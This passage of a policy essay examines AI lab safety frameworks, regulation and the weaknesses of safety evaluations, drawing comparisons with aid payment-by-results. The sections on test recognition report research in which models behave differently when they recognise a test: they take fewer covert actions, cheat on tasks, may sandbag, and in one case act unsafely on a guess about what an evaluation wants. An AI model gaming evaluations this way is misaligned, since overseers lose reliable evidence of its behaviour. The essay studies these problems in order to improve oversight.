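Karnofsky's claim about distortion is easier to test. If fear of a pause was discouraging frank assessments, Anthropic should now be more willing to admit that a threshold has been crossed or that a risk is high. Anthropic considers it plausible in its Roadmap that its models could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, so the claim may be tested soon.

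### Other labs and earlier pledges

Eleven other companies have published frameworks like Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund fear that some will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken theirs without reporting more in return. OpenAI had already weakened its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, allowing itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had written that its own adoption of safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic's exception for rivals is older than both, so the idea that a lab's caution should depend on its rivals' was already common before 2026.

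Karnofsky's account covers only Anthropic, so it can't show whether the other frameworks changed anyone's work. Studies that score companies from the outside cover more of the industry in less depth. Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined 16 companies that had made eight safety pledges to the US government from 2023 on. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. But the study scored what companies had disclosed, and a lab has good reason to keep its security measures secret. Anthropic's work on weight security would count for little in such a score unless the company wrote about it.

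At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 frameworks that followed against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. These are grades for documents, so they show that the companies kept their promise to publish but that the frameworks were thin.

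The signatories of the Seoul pledge, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. That promise is hard to reconcile with a policy that lets a lab go ahead because its rivals have.

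## What happens to safety tests when decisions depend on them?

A safety test used to matter mainly to the lab that ran it. Governments can now act on the results by fining a developer or keeping its model off the market. That gives labs more reason to test carefully, but also more reason to hope for reassuring results. Researchers have shown that many of the tests are weak. They haven't shown that labs manipulate tests of dangerous abilities to get the results they want, although the tests give them many ways to do so.

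### What now depends on a test

The European Union has the clearest powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of human control among these risks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them, and fine a developer 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The unit will probably have to rely heavily on developers' own tests.

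California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million. The law lets each developer choose its thresholds, so a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less as well as by taking more care.

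In June 2026, a federal executive order called for a voluntary framework under which labs give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The arrangement soon looked less voluntary, because that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. By mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026).

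The administration has not published the framework. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the non-profit Protect Democracy is suing for information about it. Until the framework is public, outsiders can't tell which test results would hold a model back or how much the tests matter to the decision.

Three proposals in Congress would give testing a firmer legal basis. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None had become law by 4 December 2026.

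| Proposal | Who would test | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The government could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | A model would have to meet government standards, and the regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow |

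### One evaluation from threat to decision

Anthropic's conclusion in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research shows how a lab uses tests to make a decision. The threat was that a model might pursue its own goals, and the threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Getting from that threshold to a decision took several more steps, and the company had discretion at each one.

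No test can cover everything a junior researcher does, so testers choose tasks to represent the whole job. In its 2024 review, Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced the placeholder tasks in its policy for testing autonomy, although one reading of the policy required it to amend the text first. It thought the new tasks were a better measure of work that takes an expert two to eight hours. It may well have been right, but a lab that is free to replace tasks could also drop one because a model was about to pass it.

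Testers then decide how hard to try to draw out a model's ability. For example, they can let it reason step by step, or let it make several attempts and keep the best. Some of Anthropic's 2024 evaluations left out these two techniques, though the company thought there was a low risk that it had seriously underestimated its models' abilities.

The effect of effort can be large. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The paper used these answers to estimate the share of families on which a model would be right 16 times out of 16 if it answered each variant four times. Claude Sonnet 5.5's share was 35 per cent at a low reasoning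 setting and 68 per cent at its highest, while Gemini 4 Neon's hardly changed between settings. Testers who make little effort therefore can't assume that they have underestimated every model by the same amount.

The next choice is how to turn answers into a score. The table shows three ways of scoring the same answers, in per cent.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in 16 tries | Right on all 16 tries |
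|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 100.0 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 100.0 | 85.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 99.3 | 63.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 98.5 | 25.6 |

The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when every try had to succeed. Which score matters depends on the risk. Someone who wants help with a weapon can keep asking, so for a dangerous ability it matters whether the model succeeds at least once, while a safeguard has to work every time. A lab that reported only single-try averages would make its models look less capable of harm, and its safeguards more dependable, than they are.

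The exam is not a safety test, and we can't use its figures to estimate how often a safeguard fails. The researchers chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Individual volunteers also made mistakes. They got the first question in each family right 91 per cent of the time, and nobody measured how consistent they would have been over 16 tries.

Refusals complicate scoring further. Kelly and colleagues counted a refusal as a failure because their questions were harmless. If they had ignored refusals, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67 per cent for consistency instead of 63. In a test of a dangerous ability, a refusal is good behaviour, but it can hide an ability that a jailbreak would expose.

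A test measures a model as it is that day, but people may later train it further or build better tools around it. Anthropic's first policy therefore called for a safety margin, so that its tests would give a warning well before a model reached the threshold. The company admitted in 2024 that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish this margin, and that its techniques couldn't confidently predict it.

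Finally, somebody has to decide what the scores mean. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report Anthropic published with the model, the model did so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer show it was below the threshold. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that better tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. They knew the model and the job well, but they also worked for the company that would have faced new duties if they had said yes.

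### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks used to compare models. Ren, Basart and colleagues made an influential early criticism of safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing* (2024). They gave each of several dozen models a single score for general capability, based on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and compared it with the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety scores closely tracked general capability. A developer could therefore train a larger model, do no extra safety work, and report an improvement in safety.

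Those benchmarks can still be useful, since a more knowledgeable model may really give fewer false answers, and users benefit whatever the cause. But the score can't show whether the developer worked on safety. Some of the benchmarks didn't follow the pattern, and on tests of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous. A regulator who averaged all these benchmarks into one safety grade could reward capability in one part of the grade and penalise it in another.

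A later review, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), examined 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences and found that only 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Without them, a reader can't tell whether a gap of two or three points reflects a difference between models or luck. This matters more for safety decisions than for research papers, because a score just above or below a threshold can determine whether a model needs stronger safeguards.

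Small changes to a test can also change the result a great deal. Stanford HAI describes a benchmark that tests whether models can tell knowledge from belief. Models did well when a false belief was another person's, but much worse when it was the user's. The accuracy of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, fell from 98 to 64 per cent. Anyone who tested only the easier version would have missed the problem, which matters because chatbots mostly deal with their users' beliefs.

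Safety scores also depend on whether anyone is trying to defeat the safeguards. On AILuminate, a benchmark for harmful answers, several leading models earned ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use. When testers attempted jailbreaks, every model they examined did worse. The ordinary rating can help a school judge what its pupils will see, but it is much less useful for judging misuse by a determined attacker, which most of the labs' own thresholds concern.

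Developers also choose which results to publish. Stanford HAI found that almost all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks, but few report results on responsible AI benchmarks. That makes it harder to check whether improving one safety measure made another worse, which recent studies have found often happens. For example, training that improves a model's safety can reduce its accuracy, so a model that scores well on one measure may have become worse on another.

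### When a model recognises the test

Unlike a vaccination card, an AI model can sometimes tell that it is being checked, and this can change the result. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use far better than chance, though not quite as well as people could.

Models' behaviour changes as well. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly withholding relevant information, when they recognised a test. A good score on such a test may therefore overstate how well the model will behave in use.

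The size of the error is hard to know. A lab can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from each score, because the next model may recognise different tests or respond to them differently. A good result can still be accurate, since a model may behave well in both settings or notice a test without acting on it.

A model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how the organisation checked OpenAI's GPT-5 for this by using AI to review the model's reasoning. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR also found many cases of cheating, which can make a model look more able than it is. Without the review, it might have accepted some of those scores as accurate.

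### Why thresholds resist testing

Many of these weaknesses would matter less if models were far below every threshold. If a model struggles to write a short program, even a crude test can show that it won't replace a researcher. As models improve, testers need harder tasks and more precise results, and both become more difficult to get.

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold in a year. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Tasks that challenge the best model this winter may be too easy for its successors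 by next summer. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into force, which is five doublings at this pace.

The estimates became less precise as models approached the top of the old test. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) soon after Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its research threshold. Cotra put the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had few very long tasks, and for many of these METR had to guess how long a person would take.

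Errors in those human times affect everything that testers calculate from them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous researcher ErnestScribbler (2026), found that a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would shift a time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 12 hours could become anything from about 5 to 28 hours. Counting the people who tried a task and failed would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

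A time horizon can be measured precisely and still be an uneven scale of AI ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a law set a threshold in hours, the same number of extra hours could represent a small or a large gain in ability.

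Better tests are possible but expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks that each take a specialist 32 hours. Having two people complete every task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million, not including the cost of designing the tasks. A large lab or a government can afford that. But if models keep improving at the present rate, someone will have to pay for another set before long, and each new set will take people longer to complete.

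Even with more time and money, a computer can check whether a program runs but not whether a research question was worth asking. METR has started to test models on work that requires this kind of judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that tests with checkable answers may overstate how close models are to replacing a researcher, but they depend on the opinions of the staff who did the scoring.

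METR's study of Anthropic shows that a threshold can be hard to judge even with unusual access. In November 2026, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration.

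Anthropic's current threshold also involves a doubling, but it is measured against the average pace of 2018 to 2024, a different baseline from METR's. METR's estimate therefore doesn't show whether the threshold has been reached. If progress in 2024 and 2025 was already faster than the earlier average, the estimate is more than a doubling by Anthropic's standard. But AI's contribution may be less than a doubling if it caused only part of the acceleration. Even if the baselines matched, the interval around METR's estimate would be too wide to tell.

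Readers can't do much to settle the matter themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the people with the least stake in the answer knowing less than METR or Anthropic. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it.

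### Weak tests and bent tests

A weak test can mislead because its tasks are too easy or its sample is too small. In a bent test, someone chose the tasks, effort, cut-off or timing to get the result they wanted. The two can look identical from outside. For example, if a lab doesn't let a model reason step by step, the score will be too low whether the lab forgot or did it on purpose.

Weak tests also make results easier to distort. Suppose a lab has to add safeguards if a model answers at least 90 out of 100 questions correctly. A model that would average 92 has an 18 per cent chance of scoring below 90 on a single test. If the lab gives it three equally hard tests and reports only the lowest score, that chance rises to 44 per cent, even though every answer is genuine.

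The evidence that safety tests are weak is strong, coming from different research groups, covering many models, and including the labs' own admissions. There is much less evidence that relying on tests for decisions distorts them, and the clearest case involves a test of capability rather than safety. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on a popular public leaderboard before it released Llama 4. A company that tries many versions and publishes the best result benefits from luck as well as quality. Meta wanted a high score on the leaderboard, whereas a lab usually has reason to want a low score on a test of dangerous ability.

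The public evidence on those tests shows only a motive and an opportunity to manipulate them. Karnofsky described heavy pressure on Anthropic's judgements about thresholds, and the company has redefined several thresholds. Neither fact shows that anyone changed a test to get a lower score. Anthropic's tests lacked some techniques in 2024, but that could have been due to haste, and the company disclosed it.

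Labs also have a reason not to hide some abilities. They sell their models partly on coding ability, so it would be awkward to advertise a model as an excellent programmer while reporting that it fails simple programming tasks in a safety test. This reason is weaker for the ability to help make biological weapons, since no lab wants to advertise that.

Researchers studying vaccination figures compared a vaccine that earned money with one that didn't. Better evidence of bending at AI labs could come from the same kind of comparison, between a lab's results on tests that trigger costly safeguards and its results on similar tests that trigger nothing. It would be suspicious if the lab consistently got less out of its models on the tests that trigger safeguards. Scores that gathered just below cut-offs would also be suspicious, but the few leading labs each release only a handful of major models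 a year, so chance could easily produce the same pattern.

The idea that safety tests will be distorted when decisions depend on them is still a prediction, though a reasonable one. Fines and licences make a bad result more damaging for a lab, and the multitask model implies that labs will put more effort into whatever determines that result. Some of that effort could go into making models safer and some into choosing tests that suit the lab. Most of the new legal powers are too recent for anyone to know how much goes into each.

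### Is an imperfect test better than none?

In an invented group of 100 models, 20 are dangerous. A weak test catches 14 of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 8 of the other 80. A distorted version of the test catches only 7 and still wrongly flags 8.

| | No test | Weak test | Bent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Chance that a model that passes is dangerous | – | 8% | 15% |
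| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | – | 64% | 47% |

A test's value depends on what people would have done without it. If developers would otherwise release every model without extra protection, both tests help, since even the bent one catches 7 models that nobody would have stopped. But if developers would otherwise protect every model, the weak test does harm, because 6 dangerous models pass and lose their safeguards. A regulator may also mistake the bent test for a merely weak one, and so think a model that passes is about half as likely to be dangerous as it really is.

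Labs can reduce this harm by treating an unclear result as a reason for caution, as Anthropic did with its level 3 safeguards. A lab that took unclear results as permission to proceed would get much less protection from the same tests.

Imperfect tests are also more reliable for some questions than others. ErnestScribbler found that time horizons for individual models were unreliable, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. A government can use the trend to judge how soon it will need new rules, even if it can't use the estimate for one model to decide on a licence.

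In January 2026, for example, Cotra expected the best time horizon to be about 24 hours at the end of the year. A few weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was estimated at 12 hours. She didn't take that figure literally, but she concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative. Even the bottom of the estimate's wide interval was slightly above the estimate of about five hours for the previous leader, which Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier.

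Other evidence can make up for some of a test's weaknesses. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about whether the results might be misleading, and the answers made METR more confident in the results. METR also warned that this approach would need considerable work to keep up with more capable models. A checklist depends on honest answers, but it can reveal problems that a score can't, such as testers lacking access to the model's full reasoning.

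## Where does the comparison between aid agencies and AI labs hold?

Clist's checklist covers the measure, the agent and the principal. In AI safety, the agent is the lab. The principal is harder to identify because the public bears the risk, while a non-profit, a government or the lab itself does the judging. The table applies the main parts of the checklist to the three kinds of safety metric.

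| | Scorecards | Commitments | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the measure close to the goal? | Not very, since it depends on what labs disclose | Sometimes. A jailbreak target is close, a promise to publish is not | Fairly close for dangerous abilities, less so for behaviour in use |
| How strong is the reward or penalty? | Weak | Weak, except for a promise to pause | Potentially strong |
| Does the lab already want the result? | Some labs do, but low scorers seem to care least | Partly | It wants safe models, but also wants to release them |
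| Does the lab control the result? | Largely | Largely, except for the hardest security standards | It controls the test more than the model's abilities |
| How long does the arrangement last? | Indefinitely, with new grades about twice a year | Until the lab revises it | For one model, and tests date quickly |
| Can anyone enforce it? | Only through publicity | Rarely | Some governments can |

None of these metrics measures the chance of a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute chose indicators that showed meaningful differences between companies, and it acknowledges that this may undervalue safety culture. DFID's governance staff had a similar problem when country offices had to use numbers to bid for money. Evaluations come closest to the goal when they test for a dangerous ability, since a model that really can't help design a weapon won't do so for anyone. Tests of behaviour are further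 from it, because a model that behaves well in a test may still behave badly in use.

The penalties don't match the quality of the measures. Clist recommended either small rewards with a fair measure or large rewards with an excellent one, and concluded that aid schemes that did neither performed worse than conventional aid. A scorecard resembles the first option, since a bad grade does a lab little harm. An evaluation that can keep a product off the market carries a large penalty, so by Clist's standard it should be excellent, but few evaluations are.

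Aid offers little evidence about reluctant recipients. DFID mostly chose recipients that shared its aims, so Clist found hardly any cases in which a donor tried to influence one with fundamentally different objectives. The labs with the worst grades may resemble those reluctant recipients. xAI, for example, already scored poorly and then stopped answering the survey.

Labs control most of what scorecards and commitments cover, which should make rewards more effective. Evaluations are a harder case, because changing a test is easier than removing an ability from a trained model. Short time horizons are another problem. Clist describes an experiment in Indonesia in which performance-related grants improved some health and education indicators more than ordinary grants did over 18 months, but the advantage had disappeared by 30 months. A lab tested before each release may likewise concentrate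 on improvements that will show up in time for the test.

Enforcement can fail even when the rules are clear. Donors that withheld a reward could undo the penalty by giving the recipient the money through another programme. Governments that want to use a lab's models might be similarly reluctant to punish it for long.

### No survey can count catastrophes that haven't happened

Researchers exposed Gavi's inflated vaccination counts by visiting families. They have no similar way to check how likely an AI catastrophe was last year, and a record without catastrophes is weak evidence that the risk is low. A lab with a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year would have a 95 per cent chance of getting through five years without one. If the yearly risk were 5 per cent, the chance would still be 77 per cent.

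The aid lesson about checking reports against an independent count therefore doesn't apply to the outcome that matters most, but the warning behind it becomes stronger. Clist uses "fool's gold" for measured success that may be indistinguishable from real success, and thinks that in most payment-by-results contracts nobody will ever know which it was. That uncertainty is normal for catastrophic AI risk.

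Labs can count smaller failures, such as successful jailbreaks, but the oil industry shows the danger of relying too much on such counts. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, later found that BP had mistaken falling personal injury rates for a sign that it was managing the risk of such accidents acceptably. Falls and cuts have different causes from explosions. Similarly, fewer jailbreaks would be good evidence about misuse but poor evidence about whether a model might escape its operators' control.

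### Labs profit from what the metrics judge

Customers and investors already strongly reward labs for building capable products. So even before a regulator measures anything, safety work is in the same position as the care that went uncounted at the hypothetical clinic.

An aid donor worried that metrics will distort staff's work can pay a fixed sum and hope that they divide their time sensibly, but a regulator that drops a safety metric leaves in place the commercial reward for product development. The aid sector's argument for weak incentives is therefore weaker for labs. Even a flawed safety measure may be worth rewarding if it draws effort mainly from product development, though not if it draws effort from more important safety work.

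AI labs don't always put commercial interests first. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have also said they support having the option of a pause. But none promised to stop first, and they would stop only if companies in several countries, including China, did so at the same time and on verifiable terms.

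An agent usually knows better than the principal whether a deal will be easy to fulfil. DFID paid Rwanda for increases in the number of children sitting exams, and Clist found that much of the payment apparently reflected changes in the number of children of exam age. This advantage is greater for labs because they also write many of their own measures. A lab that sets its own threshold may know a good deal about what its next model will be able to do.

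### A model can react to the test

The study by Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models took fewer covert actions when they recognised a test, and it also found evidence that this recognition caused the change. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) notes that covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed models' reasoning about being tested and decreased when they added such reasoning.

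Newer models seem to do this more. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the pseudonymous writer cheema (2026) examines Anthropic's published audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, readings of the model's internal state suggested that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. The writer objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

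In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With the same line added, the previous version's rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

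Tests can make models look worse than they are, so evaluators can't assume that a good score is the best case. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied six models that had to respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose or a false one shifted the results a lot, in opposite directions. This might help explain the earlier experiment, since the added line hinted at what the benchmark measured.

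In one episode of *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, a model suspected that it was in a simulated test and that it perhaps ought to refuse a hazardous instruction to pour something. It guessed wrong, reasoning that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and poured. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accounted for most of the episodes in which a model suspected a test. It acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which it had this suspicion and 39 per cent of its others. But *SayDo* found no systematic effect of such suspicions on outcomes.

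Aid has no equivalent of this problem, so its lessons about audits do not apply here. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer match. Their software recognised official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them, and researchers found much higher emissions when they measured the cars on the road. But Volkswagen wrote that software deliberately, whereas a model can learn to behave differently during tests without anyone at the lab intending it, so the lab may be as badly misled as the regulator.

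### Speed and secrecy

Clist favoured long contracts because they give recipients time to experiment, but they work only if the measure remains useful throughout. Although the AI Safety Index comes out twice a year, DeepSeek released V4 after the Future of Life Institute had chosen the companies for the summer 2026 edition. So the advice to fix a measure for many years is weaker for AI labs.

The pace of change also makes it harder to tell whether a lab that changes its measure needs a new one or is avoiding a bad result. A model can outgrow a test within months, whereas Rwanda's teachers had not outgrown their first English test when they took a different one.

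Secrecy at AI labs makes the aid record less reassuring. Researchers in Zimbabwe could check whether clinics had neglected unrewarded services, but few outsiders can see which safety work a lab has neglected. The absence of documented harm at a lab is therefore weaker evidence that no harm occurred. The finding that distortions are possible applies to labs better than the finding that the feared distortions were often small.

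### Do lab staff share the mission?

Honig's answer to bad targets was to trust the people closest to the work, but this only makes sense if they want the right things. He develops this condition in *Managing for Motivation as Public Performance Improvement Strategy in Education* (Honig, 2022), where he contrasts two approaches drawn from the management theorist Douglas McGregor. "Route X" steers staff with monitoring, targets and rewards. "Route Y" gives them autonomy and support and lets them see what their work achieves. He expects Route Y to do better when work is hard to monitor and when staff are mission-motivated, meaning they pursue the organisation's goals without supervision or reward.

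One of his best examples is a randomised trial by Muhammad Yasir Khan among government health workers in Pakistan. Some workers could earn bonuses for home visits. Others received no bonus but watched a video about the purpose of their work and discussed it once a month for three months. The workers with bonuses made the most visits, but the discussions did more for children's health. Workers who took part in them did better check-ups and better explained to parents how to prevent disease.

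Another trial, in Punjab, Pakistan, involved officials who bought goods such as stationery. Giving them more autonomy worked better than performance pay, according to Honig's 2024 lecture slides. This was a hard test for Route Y because the purchases were easy to monitor and the officials could take kickbacks.

Tight control can also drive away the people an organisation most needs. Honig and two colleagues studied social workers in Detroit who had won a competitive scholarship for people committed to child welfare. The more committed they were, the more likely they were to leave child protective services, where procedures kept them from helping children. *Supportive management practice and intrinsic motivation go together in the public service* (Honig, 2021) uses more than four million survey observations from five countries and finds that staff with more autonomy were also more motivated.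 This is an association, and it may arise partly because managers give more freedom to staff who are already motivated.

Committed people have left AI labs too. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in 2024 and said safety had taken a back seat to products. He then joined Anthropic. But Leike objected to the company's priorities rather than to excessive paperwork, and giving individual researchers more freedom would not necessarily have changed those priorities.

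It is also harder to tell how many lab employees are mission-motivated. Honig infers public servants' commitment partly from the fact that many of them could earn more elsewhere. Frontier labs pay very well, so working for one is weaker evidence of commitment. Clist cites an Indonesian experiment supporting the common belief that higher pay attracts people who care less about an organisation's aims. Many lab employees may still care a great deal about safety, but their choice of employer isn't enough to establish that.

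Sincere commitment to a lab's mission could make an employee less cautious. An aid agency's mission is usually close to what the public wants from it, but a lab's mission may include building powerful AI before less careful rivals do. An employee who believes in that mission could conclude that a worrying but unclear test result shouldn't delay a release, because delay would help those rivals.

### Discretion or rigid rules?

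Honig suggests imagining a work-to-rule strike, in which employees do only what their contracts and monitoring require. If performance would collapse, the rules leave out much of what matters. Safety researchers who worked to rule would run the listed tests but ignore strange behaviour that nobody had thought to list. This is a good reason to let researchers follow their own suspicions. Control may also reduce effort by signalling distrust. In a laboratory experiment that Clist describes, people did less for a principal who imposed a minimum level of performance than for one who left the choice to them.

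Giving overseers discretion may also help. Clist describes a donor that wants better governance but has only flawed indicators of it. If the recipient doesn't know which indicators will count, its best way to win future aid is to govern better. A regulator free to examine any part of a lab's work might get a similar response, but it would need good judgement and the power to withhold something the lab wants.

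The case for rigid rules depends mostly on how much damage a bad decision can do. Honig concedes in *Be the Solution*, published by the Mahbub ul Haq Research Centre, that tight controls often limit the harm done by the worst official, though they prevent others from doing useful work. Suppose discretion improves 99 decisions by one unit each and makes one decision worse. Discretion is better by 79 units if the bad decision does 20 units of harm, but rules are better by 901 if it does 1,000. An incompetent aid adviser may ruin a town's project, whereas a lab could release a model that does more harm than all the lab's good decisions can offset. The aid sector's argument for discretion is much weaker for decisions of that kind.

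Competition is another reason for rules, because it can lead managers to pressure employees who have discretion. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the safety approval work on the 737 MAX, which Boeing was developing to compete with a new Airbus. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents in this role said they had perceived potential undue pressure. Most of these employees presumably wanted safe aircraft, but their careers depended on Boeing. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Formal rules weren't enough either, since the regulator had certified the aircraft.

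Honig's own theory allows for such failures. He accepts that Route Y is more open to fraud and abuse, and that it may lower performance where staff don't care about the mission and can't be brought to care. The Developmental Leadership Program's *Mission driven bureaucrats* also warns that Route Y is unlikely to produce quick results, which is a drawback in an industry that changes within months.

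Honig's argument is about how managers should treat their staff. It gives a lab's leaders good reasons to let researchers decide what to investigate. It gives a government much less reason to trust those leaders, who have investors to satisfy and rivals to beat, so the two relationships don't need the same rules. He argues that agencies can often give staff more freedom without reducing existing controls. A lab could likewise let researchers search for dangers as they see fit and still be bound by a fixed rule about what it must do when they find one.

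## Which arrangements keep measures honest and useful?

A fixed rule about what a lab must do when it finds a danger still depends on someone measuring the danger honestly. Aid donors have tried several ways to keep measures honest, and the best supported is to compare the rewarded figure with one that earns nobody any money. Random audits also catch false reports, but their cost varies widely between schemes and they don't reveal neglected work. AI labs have started to adopt similar arrangements, mostly voluntarily, but they often still decide who checks them or what the checkers may publish.

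### Matching the reward to the measure

Clist and Dercon want the strength of a reward to depend mainly on the quality of the measure. They say any result that triggers a payment should be "extremely hard to dispute" and able to stand up in court. Clist later turned their principle into two designs, "small" and "big" payment by results.

| | Small | Big |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Weak | Strong |
| Measure | Fair and very simple, possibly an output | Excellent, ideally an outcome, possibly complex |
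| Verification | Has to be cheap | Can be expensive |
| Length of contract | Can be short | Long, with several payments on the same measure |
| Recipient's freedom | Matters less | Essential, with easy changes of plan |
| What the donor must get right | The project | The measure, and the ability to withhold money |

Clist found small designs in northern Uganda, Nepal and some of the World Bank's health schemes. The small designs helped when the project was already sound and the payment drew attention to a real bottleneck. Otherwise they only added costs. He found no example of the big design, so the case for it is still theoretical.

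Whether a financial incentive is weak or strong depends on who faces it. In the Girls' Education Challenge, tying 10 per cent of a contract to results was enough to hold an NGO's attention, while some governments barely responded to agreements worth millions of pounds that paid only for results. California's maximum fine is small for a frontier lab, but the EU's is not, because it rises with turnover.

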